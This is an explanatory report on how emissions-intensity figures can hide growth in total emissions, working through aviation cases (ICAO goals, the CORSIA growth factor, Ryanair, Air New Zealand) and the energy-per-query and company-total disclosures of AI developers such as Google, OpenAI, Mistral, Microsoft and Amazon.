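| Net zero by 2050 | IATA and ICAO | Net total | Yes, unless cleaner fuel, removals or offsets cover it |

If traffic grows 4% a year and intensity falls 2% a year, airlines meet ICAO's efficiency goal every year, but their emissions are 61% higher after 25 years. Something close to this happened between 2013 and 2019 on international flights, which are the flights ICAO's goal covers. Graver and colleagues' figures give a fall in intensity on those flights from 98 to 86 grams per passenger-kilometre, or about 2% a year. Emissions from the same flights rose 35%.

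Growth can make an efficiency goal easier to reach. An expanding airline buys new aircraft that burn less fuel than its fleet average, so the average improves even if the old aircraft keep flying. Graver and colleagues note that new aircraft types sometimes add to the world's fleet instead of replacing older models.

Efficiency goals are still hard to meet. IATA's net intensity fell by only 0.5% a year between 2019 and 2024, well short of either goal. The pandemic and late aircraft deliveries contributed more to the shortfall than traffic growth did.

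The industry's publicity tends to cite emissions intensity. The Air Transport Action Group, an industry coalition, writes in *The next five years will be decisive for aviation decarbonisation* that CO2 per seat-kilometre has fallen 54% in 35 years. Growth of 117% in seat-kilometres would cancel a cut of that size, and according to Ritchie, passenger demand has quadrupled since 1990, a rise of 300%.

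ICAO's goals for total emissions apply to net emissions. ICAO (2026) describes two aspirational goals, carbon-neutral growth from 2020 in the medium term and net zero by 2050 in the long term. Neither prohibits airlines from burning more fuel. Airlines can meet the medium-term goal with rising emissions if they pay for enough reductions elsewhere, and ICAO has a scheme for this.

### CORSIA's growth factor

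The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) requires airlines to offset international emissions above a baseline. It applies to routes between participating countries, which numbered 126 in 2024. Airlines offset by buying and cancelling emissions units, each representing one tonne of CO2.

Each year ICAO calculates a single number, the sector's growth factor:

growth factor = (this year's emissions − baseline emissions) ÷ this year's emissions

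ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector's Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025) gives emissions of 361.16 million tonnes for 2024 on routes subject to offsetting. The baseline is 305.52 million tonnes, or 85% of 2019 emissions on the same routes. The growth factor is the excess over the baseline divided by 2024 emissions, 55.64 ÷ 361.16, or 0.154. Governments multiply each airline's covered emissions by this factor, so an airline that emitted 10 million tonnes on these routes has to offset 1.54 million before any deduction for approved fuels.

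The 15.4% factor is the share of this year's emissions that airlines would have to eliminate to return to the baseline. It is lower than the growth rate, 18.2%, because ICAO divides the increase by this year's emissions instead of by the baseline. The calculation follows the break-even rule: 0.182/1.182 is 0.154.

| Year | Published growth factor |
|---|---|
| 2021, 2022 and 2023 | 0 |
| 2024, first published October 2025 | 0.15948315 |
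| 2024, revised December 2025 | 0.15405257 |

The first version for 2024 appears on the page of Abatable, a carbon-market company. The revision cut every airline's obligation by about 3%.

The choice of baseline matters far more than the revision. According to IATA's *Fact sheet CORSIA*, governments first agreed to use the average of 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic made 2020 useless as a reference year. ICAO instead used 2019 emissions for the pilot years and 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024. Emissions on the covered routes in 2024 were 0.5% above their 2019 level, so with that full level as the baseline, airlines would have had to offset about 1.7 million tonnes instead of 55.6 million.

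A low baseline also makes the obligation very sensitive to growth. If covered emissions rise 4%, from 361 to 376 million tonnes, the excess over the baseline rises 26%, from 56 to 70 million. In the central scenario of IATA's *Upscaling CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units* (2026), airlines need 56 million units for 2024, 70 million for 2025 and 87 million for 2026. By late October IATA had lowered its forecast for 2026, partly because geopolitical disruption had reduced demand for flights, and expected airlines to need 169.5 to 214.8 million units for the three years together. According to Thome's *CORSIA* (2026), which reproduces IATA's chart, only about 43 million were available.

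CORSIA applies the same factor to every airline, regardless of the airline's own growth. If two airlines each emit 10 million tonnes and one has doubled in size since 2019 while the other has shrunk, both offset 1.54 million tonnes. Better fuel efficiency reduces an airline's offsetting requirement only by reducing its total emissions.

CORSIA's offsetting requirement covers only part of the total, however. International aviation emitted 597 million tonnes in 2024, according to Abatable, so about 40% lay outside the requirement, and CORSIA excludes domestic flights altogether. The timing of offsets will also complicate IATA's table, because IATA subtracts them in the year airlines cancel them, and airlines have until January 2028 to cancel their units for 2024 to 2026. If they find enough units, net emissions will drop sharply in the years they cancel them, even if they burn the same amount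 of fuel. Readers will need the gross figure to see that the drop comes from offsets.

### Ryanair: the lowest ratio and one of the largest totals

Ryanair, Europe's largest low-cost airline, began publishing monthly bulletins of its CO2 emissions per passenger-kilometre in 2019. That September, it advertised itself in the British press as "Europe's Lowest Fares, Lowest Emissions Airline", citing 66 grams per passenger-kilometre. Television and radio advertisements called it a "low CO2 emissions airline". Several people complained, many of them arguing that no airline has low emissions.

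The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in Britain, upheld the complaints in February 2020 and told Ryanair not to run the advertisements again in the same form. The ASA accepted CO2 per passenger per unit of distance as an appropriate way to compare the footprints of passengers on different airlines. It also thought consumers would take "low emissions" to mean lower than on other airlines, not low in absolute terms. It based its ruling on two failings.

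The basis of the comparison was unclear. Ryanair did not say in its television and radio advertisements what it had measured. In the press advertisement it gave the figure and credited young aircraft, full cabins and new engines, but left out seat density, which it listed among the causes in its reply to the ASA. It also compared itself with only four other "major" airlines, although "major" has no agreed definition and the headline was about all of Europe.

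Ryanair's evidence was also too weak. A chart from Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, ranked Ryanair first of 27 airlines for traffic and fifth for CO2. The chart did not give the ratio of emissions to traffic, and other airlines on it also had low emissions for their share of traffic. A second ranking, by the company Brighter Planet, dated from 2011 and left out some well-known airlines.

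The ruling therefore did not settle whether an airline that advertises its ratio should also state its total. On the ASA's reasoning, Ryanair could have run a similar claim with a clearer explanation and better data. Ryanair emitted 9.9 million tonnes in 2018, according to records from the EU's emissions trading system, which put it among the ten largest emitters in Europe, on a list dominated by coal-fired power stations. Green News' *Ryanair adverts ‘misleading’ public on flight emissions* (2020) mentions that critics had called it the continent's "worst polluting" airline. This does not contradict the advertisement, because the advertisement ranked airlines by emissions per passenger-kilometre and the critics judged Ryanair by its total emissions.

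Ryanair stood by its figure after the ruling, and The Independent quoted its reply that 66 grams was 25% below the other major European airlines. Ryanair also uses this comparison to argue that passengers who switch to it from a less efficient airline cut total emissions. If the rival emits 88 grams per passenger-kilometre, one passenger who switches saves 22 kg of CO2 on a 1,000 km flight.

A passenger who switches to Ryanair reduces total emissions only if the rival then flies less. If the rival keeps its schedule, whether it sells the seat cheaply to someone else or leaves it empty, its fuel use hardly changes and Ryanair's is added to it. Each passenger who flies only because of the low fares adds 66 kg on that same flight, as much as three switchers save. Even if rivals cut their flights in proportion to the passengers they lose, total emissions would rise unless more than three-quarters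 of Ryanair's passengers would otherwise have flown with those rivals. If Ryanair's efficiency advantage were only 10%, the required share would be nine in ten.

Ryanair's bulletins don't give that share, and estimating it would require a study of how travellers respond to fares. Flights within Europe became 13% less carbon-intensive between 2013 and 2019, but their total emissions rose 35%. Ryanair carried 152 million passengers in 2019 and was aiming for 200 million by the mid-2020s. If the average trip stayed the same length, that 32% growth would raise Ryanair's total emissions unless its intensity fell by at least 24%.

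### Air New Zealand: one target in two forms

Air New Zealand stated its 2030 climate target as both an intensity and a total. It promised to cut its carbon intensity by 28.9% from 2019, which it equated with a 16.3% cut in absolute emissions, Argus reported. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets against the Paris Agreement, validated the target in 2022.

Because Air New Zealand gave both numbers, readers could work out how much traffic growth it was planning for. Emissions at 83.7% of the 2019 level and intensity at 71.1% imply 1.18 times as much flying, or growth of about 18%. Readers could also calculate what would happen if that forecast was wrong. If the airline met its intensity target but traffic grew 30%, emissions would fall by less than 8%, and with 41% growth they would not fall at all.

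The airline dropped the target in July 2024, before traffic could test it, and left the initiative. Air New Zealand's *Air NZ withdraws from Science Based Targets initiative* (2024) attributes the decision to the supply of new aircraft, the price and availability of alternative fuels, and a lack of policy support, and mentions likely delays to its fleet renewal. All of these affect emissions per unit of flying, so they would have undermined either an intensity target or a target for total emissions. ABC News' *Air New Zealand scraps its 2030 carbon emissions target* reports the view of James Higham, who studies sustainable tourism at Griffith University, that if this airline could not do it, cutting aviation's emissions is impossible with current technology.

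In May 2025 the airline replaced the target with what it calls guidance, a forecast that it will update every August. Air New Zealand (2025) expects to emit 20% to 25% less in 2030 than in 2019. That is a larger cut than the abandoned target of 16.3%, but it is a net figure. It counts carbon credits, including those the airline must buy under CORSIA, while the Science Based Targets initiative does not let companies count credits towards targets like the old one. The announcement also gives no intensity for 2030, so readers can no longer work out how much growth the airline expects.

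## How AI developers calculate energy per query

An aircraft burns fuel only for the passengers and freight on board, but a data centre's electricity is harder to assign to individual queries. A server may process dozens of queries at once and then sit idle, and its cooling system also serves other machines. A developer that publishes energy per query has to decide how much of this electricity to attribute to queries, and then which single figure should represent millions of very different queries.

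### Google's method

Elsworth and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May of that year. They based the figure on meter readings from the data centres that serve Gemini, whereas most earlier researchers had worked from hardware specifications or tested models on a few machines of their own.

The calculation starts with a list of every model behind the Gemini app, including small models that sort prompts and route them. Google's records link each model to the machines that run it. Each machine contains accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, and a host, meaning the ordinary processors and memory that support them. Google measures electricity at the machine's power supply, adds a share for the building, sums over all the model's machines and divides by the number of prompts. For one machine:

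energy per prompt = (average power × hours assigned to the model × PUE) ÷ prompts answered

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Google's data centres average 1.09, so cooling and power conversion add 9% to the electricity used by the computing equipment.

A hypothetical machine draws 10 kilowatts on average for 24 hours and answers 1.09 million prompts. It uses 240 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and the building adds 21.6 kWh, which works out to 0.24 watt-hours per prompt. These numbers were chosen to reproduce Google's result. If the machine idles at 5 kilowatts for four of those hours, idle time accounts for 20 kWh and active work for the other 220 kWh. Google splits the active energy between accelerators and host in proportion to the power each draws, 70% and 30% in this example.

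| Component | Example machine, kWh per day | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 154 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 66 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 20 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 21.6 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **261.6** | **0.24** |

The last column matches the four components that Elsworth and colleagues publish. They also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Leaving out the other three components removes 0.10 Wh, and choosing the best sites removes another 0.04 Wh. In Google's announcement of the results, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) describe the narrower figure as optimistic at best. The full figure includes idle machines because a service that has to answer quickly at any hour needs spare capacity, which draws power even when unused.

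Google's figure for energy per query leaves out training, data storage, users' phones and laptops, and the networks that carry prompts to its data centres. Google excludes devices and outside networks because it does not control them, and it leaves training to future work. The figure covers only text prompts to Gemini, so it also excludes generated images and the AI answers in Google Search.

### How Google finds the median

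To find the median energy per prompt, Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt, counts up through the prompts each model served until it reaches half of the total, and reports the average for the model at that point. It does not rank individual prompts by energy use.

| Model | Wh per prompt | Share of prompts | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 40% | 40% |
| Medium | 0.24 | 35% | 75% |
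| Large | 2.00 | 25% | 100% |

The middle prompt went to the medium model, so the median is 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.62 Wh. If 11% of all prompts move from the medium model to the small one, the small model's share rises to 51%. The median then falls by 58% to 0.10 Wh, while the mean falls by less than 3%.

The procedure also hides differences between prompts to the same model, because a long document and a one-line question both count at that model's average. A few energy-intensive prompts raise the average, so Google's figure is probably somewhat higher than the energy used by the true median prompt.

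### The 33-fold fall

Google applied the same method to May 2024 and found that the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy, which works out to about 8 Wh. That would run a 100-watt television for nearly five minutes instead of nine seconds. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to machines that spend more of their time working. These multiply to 32 instead of 33 because of rounding.

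"Better models" covers several changes. Some Gemini models activate only part of themselves for each prompt. Google also trains small models to imitate large ones (distillation), and the small models can handle more prompts at once. Sending ordinary questions to a smaller model is a real saving if the answers are as good, and Vahdat and Dean write that quality improved over the year. But the median depends on which model serves the halfway prompt, so some of the fall may come from a change in which model that is, as in the example above. Elsworth and colleagues do not separate this effect from efficiency gains within each model.

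If the mean energy per prompt fell as much as the median, a 33-fold increase in prompts would cancel the savings. Google gives neither the mean nor the number of prompts, so an outsider cannot tell whether Gemini's total energy use rose or fell. Vahdat and Dean say in a footnote that no independent party has verified the data.

### Objections to Google's choices

Google says it uses the median because the mean is unstable. Some of the most energy-intensive prompts go to models with few users, whose machines are mostly idle, and the size of these outliers varies greatly over time. Joshi (2025), in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, objects that a paper with "Google scale" in its title describes a single query in the middle of the range. Joshi argues that Google could easily have published the average and the range as well, and left them out because they would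 make the whole system look much worse.

Joshi is guessing at Google's motive, but the rest of the objection is sound. Google can reasonably publish a median because the mean is unstable, but that is a poor reason to withhold the mean. Contrary to Joshi's other complaint, Google does in effect reveal which way the skew runs, because it attributes part of the skew to prompts that use a disproportionate amount of energy. It does not disclose the size of the skew.

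Google estimates that cooling its data centres evaporates 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water per prompt, about five drops. It multiplies the energy used by the machines, 0.22 Wh, by its average water use of 1.15 litres per kWh. *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also counts the water evaporated by power stations, and estimates that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, uses 10 to 50 mL per medium-length answer. Elsworth and colleagues compare Google's figure with the top of that range and describe the gap as orders of magnitude, although the two figures cover different water use and models five years apart.

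In OpenAI's measurements, published in December 2026, Chun and colleagues put a query's median on-site water use at 0.002 mL and the water used to generate its electricity at 0.91 mL, about 450 times as much. At the same rate per watt-hour, power stations would add roughly 0.7 mL to the water use of Google's prompt, for a total of about 0.9 mL. So the critics are right that the on-site figure excludes most of the water, but the total for Google's prompt is still far below 10 mL.

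Google reports 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt on a market-based count, which uses the emissions of the power a company contracts to buy. A location-based count uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. Li and colleagues point out that buying renewable energy can make a company's market-based footprint lower than its location-based one. In 2024, Google's market-based emission factor was 94 grams of CO2e per kWh, and its location-based factor was 345 grams.

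| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for one median prompt | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Making the hardware, and other sources | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| **Total per prompt** | **0.033 g** | **0.093 g** |

The choice between market-based and location-based emission factors also affects the trend. Google reports that electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold, because energy use fell 33-fold and market-based emissions per kWh fell 1.4-fold. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 grams per kWh, which would make the improvement about 35-fold. Google's use of the market-based method follows a recognised standard, and it publishes both factors, so readers can redo the calculation. But its headline figure reflects purchases of clean power that may have been generated far from the data centre that answered the prompt.

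### OpenAI's two figures

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman did not explain how the figure was calculated, what it covered, or which models it applied to. Elsworth and colleagues concluded that nobody could compare it with other estimates, and Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed having a real figure but noted that much information was missing. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a help page last updated in June 2026, cites an independent estimate of about 0.3 Wh and acknowledges that the company had not published energy benchmarks for models such as GPT-4.

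Chun and colleagues filled much of that gap six months later. OpenAI rents its data centres, so it could not read its own meters as Google did. The researchers sampled 0.1% of user queries to ChatGPT and Codex in July 2026, traced each one to the servers that worked on it, and combined hourly measurements of chip energy with records from three cloud providers. They gave each query a share of the electricity for processors, memory, networking, cooling, electrical losses and idle equipment. The median query used 0.33 Wh.

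The sample is large enough, since it would contain 2.5 million queries a day at the July 2025 rate of 2.5 billion AI queries a day. Its coverage is weaker, because the providers' records include only a little more than a quarter of OpenAI's inference capacity. If the other sites run older chips or keep more machines idle, the true median is higher.

Unlike Google, OpenAI includes image and audio requests and a coding tool, and takes the median over individual queries instead of over models. Its carbon figure of 0.15 grams is about five times Google's, but for American sites OpenAI used the emissions of the regional grid in the hour each query ran. On a location-based count, Google's electricity comes to 0.083 grams, which reduces the gap to less than twofold. Much of the remaining gap comes from OpenAI's higher energy per query.

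Chun and colleagues also give an average and a 90th percentile, the level that only the most energy-intensive 10% of queries exceed, and they discuss how to divide the energy used in pretraining among queries. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A share based on pretraining alone omits later training and unsuccessful experiments.

Altman's 0.34 Wh and the new 0.33 Wh can't show whether ChatGPT's energy use per query has changed, because that would take two averages or two medians with the same boundary. Altman gave an average, while Chun and colleagues gave a median, and the new figure also covers Codex, an AI tool that carries out whole programming jobs. Heavy queries pull an average up, so if Altman meant a true average, the median in June 2025 was probably below 0.34 Wh, perhaps well below, and the typical query may have become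 heavier since then. The average in July 2026 may also have been well above 0.33 Wh.

### Mistral, and estimates from outside

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, produced with the French environment agency ADEME and the consulting firm Carbone 4. A life-cycle assessment aims to count a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. A 400-token answer, roughly 300 words, accounts for 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 mL of water, about 38 times and 170 times Google's figures. The gap cannot be attributed to efficiency, because the two companies' figures cover different activities, electricity grids and models. Mistral's carbon figure also cannot be converted into watt-hours, because it includes emissions from making servers.

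Before developers published any figures, outside researchers estimated energy per query. Alex de Vries-Gao calculated in 2023 that a query to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, might use around 3 Wh, and people repeated that number for years. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* updated the assumptions about chips, model size and answer length, and estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, a later model. Epoch AI considers even this lower figure on the high side, but warns that long inputs and reasoning models can use substantially more.

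Researchers can also run openly available models and measure the electricity directly, but their results vary too. Elsworth and colleagues found that two sets of tests differed sixfold for the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, from about 0.3 to 1.7 Wh per prompt. A common cause of such gaps is batching, or processing many prompts together. A server draws much of its power however many prompts it is processing, so a full batch spreads that power over more prompts, much as a higher load factor spreads an aircraft's fuel use over more passengers. Some tests process one prompt at a time to keep conditions equal, which makes the energy per prompt higher than it would be with full batches.

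The Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, in its 2026 *Joule* version, is an attempt to model efficient serving realistically. According to Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, the estimate is based on each server's power, the number of tokens it produces, batching and the data centre's overhead. The median is 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the estimates fall between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The median comes from modelled conditions, so it does not describe any company's real traffic. IntuitionLabs' *AI inference energy joules per task* reports that the study's figure rises about thirteenfold, to 3.91 Wh, for long, reasoning-style answers.

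| Source | Figure | Type of figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Average of the model that served the middle prompt | Gemini text prompts, May 2025 |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | "Average", undefined | ChatGPT queries, 2025 |
| Chun and colleagues | 0.33 Wh | Median of sampled queries | ChatGPT and Codex, July 2026 |
| Mistral | 1.14 g CO2e | One 400-token answer | Life cycle of Mistral Large 2 |
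| Microsoft study | 0.31 Wh | Median of modelled estimates | Large models, served efficiently |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | Single estimate | A typical GPT-4o query |

Several methods now give estimates of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 Wh for an ordinary chat answer, which is good evidence that the old figure of 3 Wh is about ten times too high for such answers. They provide much less evidence about other uses.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, appears to have published nothing comparable. Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference*, a 2026 company blog post, found no figures from Anthropic for energy per query or emissions. *OpenAI被指排放将超挪威爱尔兰总和，环保组织向联合国投诉*, a 2026 report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says only that Anthropic and OpenAI had rarely disclosed their emissions. Developers that do publish a figure give it for a whole product rather than for each model.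 Brainpool AI found no official figure for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2, so a customer choosing between those models had only outside estimates.

### What a median misses

Suppose an AI service answers 100 queries. Most are simple questions that use 0.3 Wh each. A few are agent tasks, in which the system works through many steps on its own, and these use 30 Wh each.

| Agent tasks per 100 queries | Median | Mean | Total | Agent tasks' share of energy |
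|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 Wh | 0.30 Wh | 30 Wh | 0% |
| 5 | 0.3 Wh | 1.79 Wh | 178.5 Wh | 84% |
| 10 | 0.3 Wh | 3.27 Wh | 327 Wh | 92% |
| 40 | 0.3 Wh | 12.18 Wh | 1,218 Wh | 99% |

Increasing the number of agent tasks from 5 to 10 raises total energy by 83%, but the median energy per query doesn't change until half of all queries are agent tasks.

A 90th percentile can miss growth in agent tasks. With 5 agent tasks in 100 queries, it is still 0.3 Wh, because the agent tasks all fall in the top tenth. With 11, it jumps to 30 Wh. If agent tasks grew from 1% to 9% of a developer's queries, its average would rise fivefold, from 0.6 to 3 Wh, but both percentiles would stay the same. The average is therefore the most useful of the three figures Chun and colleagues provide for tracking growth.

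The IEA's estimates of energy per query range from 0.05 Wh for simple text to 50 Wh for agents that use reasoning, a thousandfold difference. At those extremes, one agent task in a thousand queries would use about as much energy as the other 999 together.

A median energy figure per query can miss rapid growth in heavy use. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's own usage data by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Within OpenAI, the median researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Energy use does not rise in proportion to tokens, because models and chips also improve.

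### Which unit to divide by

A passenger-kilometre was much the same service in 2019 as in 1990, but what counts as a query has changed. In 2023 a query usually meant a question and a few paragraphs in reply, and by 2026 it could mean a day's programming. Dividing energy use by a unit other than queries can fix part of this problem.

Energy per token accounts for differences in query length, and outsiders can estimate it. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026) estimates it for Kimi K3, an openly available model. The server has eight chips that use about 1.4 kilowatts each, and the remaining equipment adds 1.5 kilowatts, for a total of 12.7. If the server produces 10,000 tokens a second in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, a million tokens take 100 seconds and 0.42 kWh, and a 500-token answer uses 0.21 Wh. At half the speed and the same power, the time and energy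 double, so the result depends heavily on how busy the server is.

Energy per token is a flawed measure because a developer can lower it by producing more tokens. Suppose one model answers a question in 500 tokens at 0.4 milliwatt-hours (mWh) each, and another reasons at length and uses 5,000 tokens at 0.2 mWh each. The second model uses half as much energy per token but five times as much for the answer, 1 Wh compared with 0.2 Wh.

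Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models by matching each to similar open ones. It assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so its comparisons show energy per token and leave out the effect of some models writing longer answers, as stated in its notes. It also converts the results into energy for typical chat and agent sessions, which is easier to interpret. Its default PUE of 1.45, an American average, gives totals a third higher than Google's 1.09 would for the same machines.

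**Completed tasks.** Users care about finished work, and this unit charges a model for its failures. If a user repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then

energy per completed task = energy per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that uses 10 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time needs 20 Wh per completed task. One that uses 15 Wh and succeeds 90% of the time needs 16.7 Wh, so it is more efficient despite using more energy per attempt. Completed tasks are hard to count because someone has to judge whether each one succeeded, and tasks range from fixing a typo to rewriting a program. A developer could also lower its average by attracting more small tasks, which is the mix effect again. IntuitionLabs reports that there is no agreed figure for energy per completed task.

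Researchers can also measure how much energy or money a model needs to reach a given score on a standard test. Unlike the other units, this holds quality constant. Joshi quotes a study in which the most accurate model, a reasoning model that got 84.9% of answers right, emitted three times as much CO2 as models of similar size that answered briefly. That model looks worse per query, but it may be the only one that can reach a score of 84.9%.

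Because prices are public and energy use is harder to observe, Wickham uses cost as a stand-in for energy, assuming that environmental impact scales with cost. The assumption is convenient for a single user's rough estimate but fails when prices change for commercial reasons. If a developer halves its price to win customers, energy per dollar doubles even though energy per query stays the same.

The energy needed to reach a fixed score is also a poor guide to how much energy people will use next year. It can fall steeply while users move on to harder work that was previously out of reach, so the energy their actual requests use may not fall at all. Similarly, tracking the fuel needed to fly a 1990 timetable would measure engineering progress well but leave out every flight that airlines have added since.

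## What AI developers' totals show, and what is missing from them

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all develop AI models and own many data centres, and each publishes yearly totals for the whole company. The table gives the most recent figures and the change from the year before.

| Company | Period | Electricity | Emissions (million tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 43.6 TWh, up 37% | 14.5, up 18% |
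| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 37.0 TWh, up 24% | 21.1, up 27% |
| Amazon | 2025 | – | 80.9, up 16% |
| Meta | 2024 for electricity, 2025 for emissions | 18.4 TWh, up 20% | Up 45% |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. Google's total comes from New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026), and its growth rate from *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), the announcement by Google's sustainability chief. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that growth was 27% the year before and that Google now uses about 3.5 times as much electricity as in 2019. Microsoft's figures come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Its electricity use has grown 3.4-fold in five years. Meta's electricity figures come from its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) and run to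 2024. The 45% rise in Meta's emissions, which has led it to reconsider its climate goal, comes from *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026). Amazon's electricity cell is empty because the company states its main climate figures as emissions.

Google's figure of 14.5 million tonnes covers only the emissions it counts toward its climate goals. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* gives a total of 18.8 million tonnes under the full rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The accountants gave Google's electricity and emissions data limited assurance, which is a lighter check than an audit. Google's figure for energy per prompt has had no independent check.

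Much of the rise in emissions comes from making equipment. Emissions from capital goods, which are long-lived purchases such as buildings and servers, rose 43% at Amazon and 44% at Microsoft. They account for 45% of Amazon's increase for the year, while purchased electricity accounts for 8%. Watt-hours per query leave out these emissions because they count only the electricity that equipment uses while running.

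### Electricity and emissions can move in opposite directions

Google used 37% more electricity in 2025 but reported 2% lower operational emissions, which are the emissions from its own fuel and purchased electricity. Brandt presents these figures as evidence that Google can separate its growth from its carbon footprint. The 2% fall is market-based, meaning that it credits Google for its clean-power contracts. Google's electricity caused 2.8 million tonnes of emissions by the market-based method and 15.1 million by the location-based method. The location-based figure works out to about 347 grams per kilowatt-hour, almost the same as the 345 grams Google reported for 2024, so its location-based emissions must have grown roughly as fast as its electricity use.

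Clean-energy contracts remove 93% of Google's location-based electricity emissions in North America but 16% in Asia-Pacific, according to Ernst & Young's schedule. Google also tracks the share of its data centres' electricity that is carbon-free where and when they use it. S&P Global (2026) reports that this share fell from 66% to 65% in 2025, while the data centres' electricity use rose 38.4% to 42 TWh. Their use of electricity that was not carbon-free by this measure therefore grew by more than 40%, from about 10 to 15 TWh.

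Microsoft's market-based emissions from electricity, by contrast, rose 945% in a year, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes, although its electricity use rose only 24% and its location-based emissions 21%. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) traces much of the jump to an accounting decision. Microsoft stopped buying certificates from existing wind and solar projects, because such purchases do not necessarily lead anyone to build new ones. Google and Microsoft ended the year with nearly equal market-based emissions from electricity, Google's after a small fall and Microsoft's after a tenfold rise, while both companies' electricity use was growing fast.

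Amazon's market-based electricity emissions fell from 3.06 million tonnes in 2022 to 2.80 million in 2024. Over the same two years, its location-based emissions rose nearly 40%, according to *Vote Yes* (2026), in which the shareholder group As You Sow argues for a resolution on Amazon's data centres. As You Sow objects that the market-based figures give the impression of decline, and the objection is fair as far as energy use goes. Whether the clean-power purchases cut emissions elsewhere depends on how many of the projects would have existed without Amazon's money.

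### Ratios in company reports

Amazon and Microsoft also publish intensity figures, which have the same weakness as grams per passenger-kilometre. Amazon's emissions per dollar of revenue have fallen 38% since 2019, which the company describes as decoupling growth from emissions. But revenue rose 156% over the same period, so by the break-even rule, intensity would have had to fall 61% to keep emissions level. Amazon's total emissions rose 58%. Economists would call this relative decoupling, in which emissions grow more slowly than revenue, rather than absolute decoupling, in which emissions fall.

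Amazon's ratio also rose in 2025, by 3%, for the first time since 2019 (GeekWire, *The cost of the AI boom*, 2026). Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects the data-centre buildout to push the company's footprint up for years (McDonnell, *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*, 2026).

Microsoft publishes its emissions and its electricity use per dollar of revenue. Between the years ending June 2020 and June 2025, emissions per dollar fell 18%, but electricity use per dollar rose 75%, from 75 to 131 megawatt-hours per million dollars. The electricity ratio is the better measure of whether Microsoft has become more energy-intensive. Neither ratio reflects the growth in its total electricity use, which more than tripled, according to the same tables.

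### Why none of the totals isolates AI

Google's total includes Search, YouTube, its offices and the computing it does for cloud customers. Amazon's includes delivery vans and warehouses, and purchased electricity makes up only 5% of its emissions. Data centres used 97% of Meta's electricity in 2020, but a large part of their work is choosing posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and much of that uses an older kind of AI. Anyone calculating an AI total for Meta would have to decide whether to count that older AI.

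Fast growth in a company's electricity use is also weak evidence of how much electricity AI uses. Microsoft's electricity use rose 26%, 33%, 30%, 27% and 24% in the five years to June 2025. Growth was fastest in the year to June 2022, which ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI probably explains more of the recent increases than of the early ones, but the company total doesn't show which services caused them.

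Companies can separate AI's energy use from their total. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, measured the share of Google's energy that went to machine learning in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. It was 10% to 15% each time, with about three-fifths going to inference and two-fifths to training. Those measurements predate today's AI chatbots, so they don't show the current share.

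### Rented computing appears in someone else's accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the electricity it uses is counted in other companies' totals. Amazon's report names both as customers that run AI on its equipment. Amazon's emissions total includes the electricity they use there, along with that used by its other customers and its own shops. Companies that rent out computing power do not break their totals down by customer, so an outsider cannot add up the share of a developer that rents from several of them and publishes nothing itself.

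| Arrangement | Who counts the servers' electricity | Who counts the cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the data centre | Developer | Developer |
| Developer installs its own servers in a rented building | Developer | Depends on the contract and the accounting method |
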